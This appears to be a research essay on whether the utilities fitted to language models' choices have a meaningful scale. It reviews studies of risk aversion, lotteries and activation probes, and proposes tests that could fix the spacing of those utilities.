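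Even if we recovered the spacing perfectly, the new model might not behave like the old one, because we would not have copied the old model's decision procedure. The third AI above stores resources on a linear scale, and all its caution comes from how it weighs probabilities. If we copied its variable exactly and trained another model to maximize the expected value, the new model would be risk-neutral. The CARA AI's caution is in the variable, so a new model trained this way would also be cautious.

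A probe may also stop working as training changes the model it was built for. Gilg and colleagues found that a probe trained on the default Qwen predicted essentially nothing about a version fine-tuned to be sadistic, and vice versa. This is a problem if the reward comes from the activations of the model being trained, but scoring replies with a separate, frozen copy avoids it.

### Do fitted utilities show a scale?

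*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) evaluates language models on the axioms of expected utility. Two of these, completeness and transitivity, guarantee only a ranking. A meaningful scale also requires continuity and independence, which concern mixtures of lotteries, so evidence of scale has to come from gambles or the strength of preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues included lotteries among the outcomes they fitted utilities to, and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its possible outcomes. The difference was smaller in more capable models, including for implicit lotteries such as an election whose odds the model had to estimate.

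This result is evidence about scale, unlike accuracy on held-out pairs, because squaring all the fitted utilities would destroy the match. But the fit assumes normally distributed noise, and a falling average error doesn't show that the remaining error is small enough to predict a gamble with extreme stakes.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured the strength of preferences more directly. A language model assigns a score called a *logit* to each possible next word or symbol, and at temperature 1 the gap between two logits is the logarithm of the odds between them. Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation, answering only "A" or "B". For seven open models they read the logits, and for the others they mostly estimated the odds from repeated choices. They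 fitted the utility

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β here measures risk aversion. All 12 models were risk-averse, with β between 0.003 and 0.011. A second parameter converts utility into logits and varied from 0.04 to 1.48, but it cancels out of the estimate of β, so differences in units can't explain the differences in risk aversion.

The order of the investments was quite stable. The models always favored an investment with a higher return and lower risk, and for 11 of the 12, at least 95% of the triples tested were consistent. The strength of preference, however, changed with the menu. Adding a third investment that is worse than the other two should leave the odds between those two unchanged. On Buchanan and Foster's index, where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.12 (the odds changed by a factor of about 15) and 0.92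 (a factor of about 1.2). For most of these models, a scale inferred from one menu would therefore be wrong for another.

Risk attitudes can also depend on what is at stake. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5 shifted reliably toward choosing a sure amount when the stakes changed from the baseline to GPU costs, but Claude Sonnet 5 did not when choosing for itself.

Some uses also need a zero point, which even choices between lotteries don't determine. Ren and colleagues (2026) fitted utilities to models' preferences over experiences and used a further technique to locate zero, so they could call an experience good or bad, not just better or worse than another. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a critical review, points out that Ren and colleagues variously describe the result as tracking valenced experience, functional correlates of wellbeing and a felt state. Locating zero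 doesn't show which of these the scale measures.

### Tests that would fix the scale

The most direct test is to offer the model a choice between c for certain and a lottery between d and a, and find the probability of d that makes it indifferent. For an expected-value maximizer with the original scores, this probability is 2/3. If a probe outputs 0, 1, 4 and 9, averaging its outputs predicts 4/9, so the test would reveal the distortion. Repeating the test for each option between the best and the worst determines all the relative gaps, and any further lottery then tests whether the model maximizes expected value at all.

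Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025), in *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, collected data that could serve this purpose. They had Gemma-2-9B make 3,000 choices between gambles with outcomes of $0, $50 and $100, each time keeping the chosen gamble and replacing the other with a random one. The gambles that survive most often are the ones the model likes best. If $0 has utility 0 and $100 has utility 1, an expected-utility maximizer is indifferent between all gambles with the same value of

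p₁₀₀ + u₅₀ · p₅₀,

where the p's are probabilities and u₅₀ is the utility of $50. On a map of all the gambles, the lines of indifference should therefore be straight and parallel, and their slope gives u₅₀. Curved lines or lines that fan out would count against expected utility.

The stakes have to vary too, because the CARA AI and the AI that treats 50% as 38% both value a 50% chance of $100 at $38. If the prize is $1,000, the CARA AI values the gamble at $69 and the other AI values it at $380.

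The offers must also be close to the point where the agent is indifferent between them. Dhoot and colleagues trained models to be risk-averse with α = 0.01 by describing this character to them. One of their test questions offers an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000, with a loss of $70,000 otherwise. A risk-neutral agent takes the second gamble, but a CARA agent takes the first for any α of at least 0.0001, so the answer can't distinguish α = 0.01 from a value 100 times smaller. On questions near the point of indifference, the trained version of Gemma-4-31B was too cautious every time, so it had learned to avoid risk but not how much.

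We can estimate the gaps in value between options from how often each is chosen, without using gambles, as is done for people with the Bradley–Terry formula. This is easier for language models because we know the distribution of the noise added in sampling. At temperature zero, the choices reveal only the order of the options, as Buchanan and Foster note, but the logits still contain the gaps. Their finding about the third investment is a reason to also check whether the gaps stay the same when the set of options changes.

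A third approach is to raise the variable's value for b until the model is indifferent between b and c, and use the size of the increase to measure the gap. The increases needed to get from a to b and from b to c should then add up to the increase needed to get from a to c. Gilg and colleagues' results suggest this may fail over a wide range. When the model chose between two harmless tasks, lowering one task's value controlled the choice completely at high strengths, but raising it had little effect, perhaps because the model already valued most such tasks highly.

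Combining pushes with lotteries would test the variable and the procedure together. Suppose the model stores the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 for options a, b, c and d, and values a lottery by averaging them. It prefers c to the even lottery over a and d, and we can make it indifferent by raising d by 1 or lowering c by 0.5, a ratio of 2 to 1. If it instead stores 0, 1, 4 and 9 and averages the square roots, the changes needed are 7 and 1.75, a ratio of 4 to 1. A ratio of 2 to 1 on this and other even lotteries would show that the model averages the stored variable itself, which would justify using the variable's spacing to predict choices between new gambles. Gilg and colleagues pushed individual options but tested no lotteries. Zhu and colleagues steered choices between gambles but added their vector to the whole text, so they could not compare a push on one outcome with a push on another.
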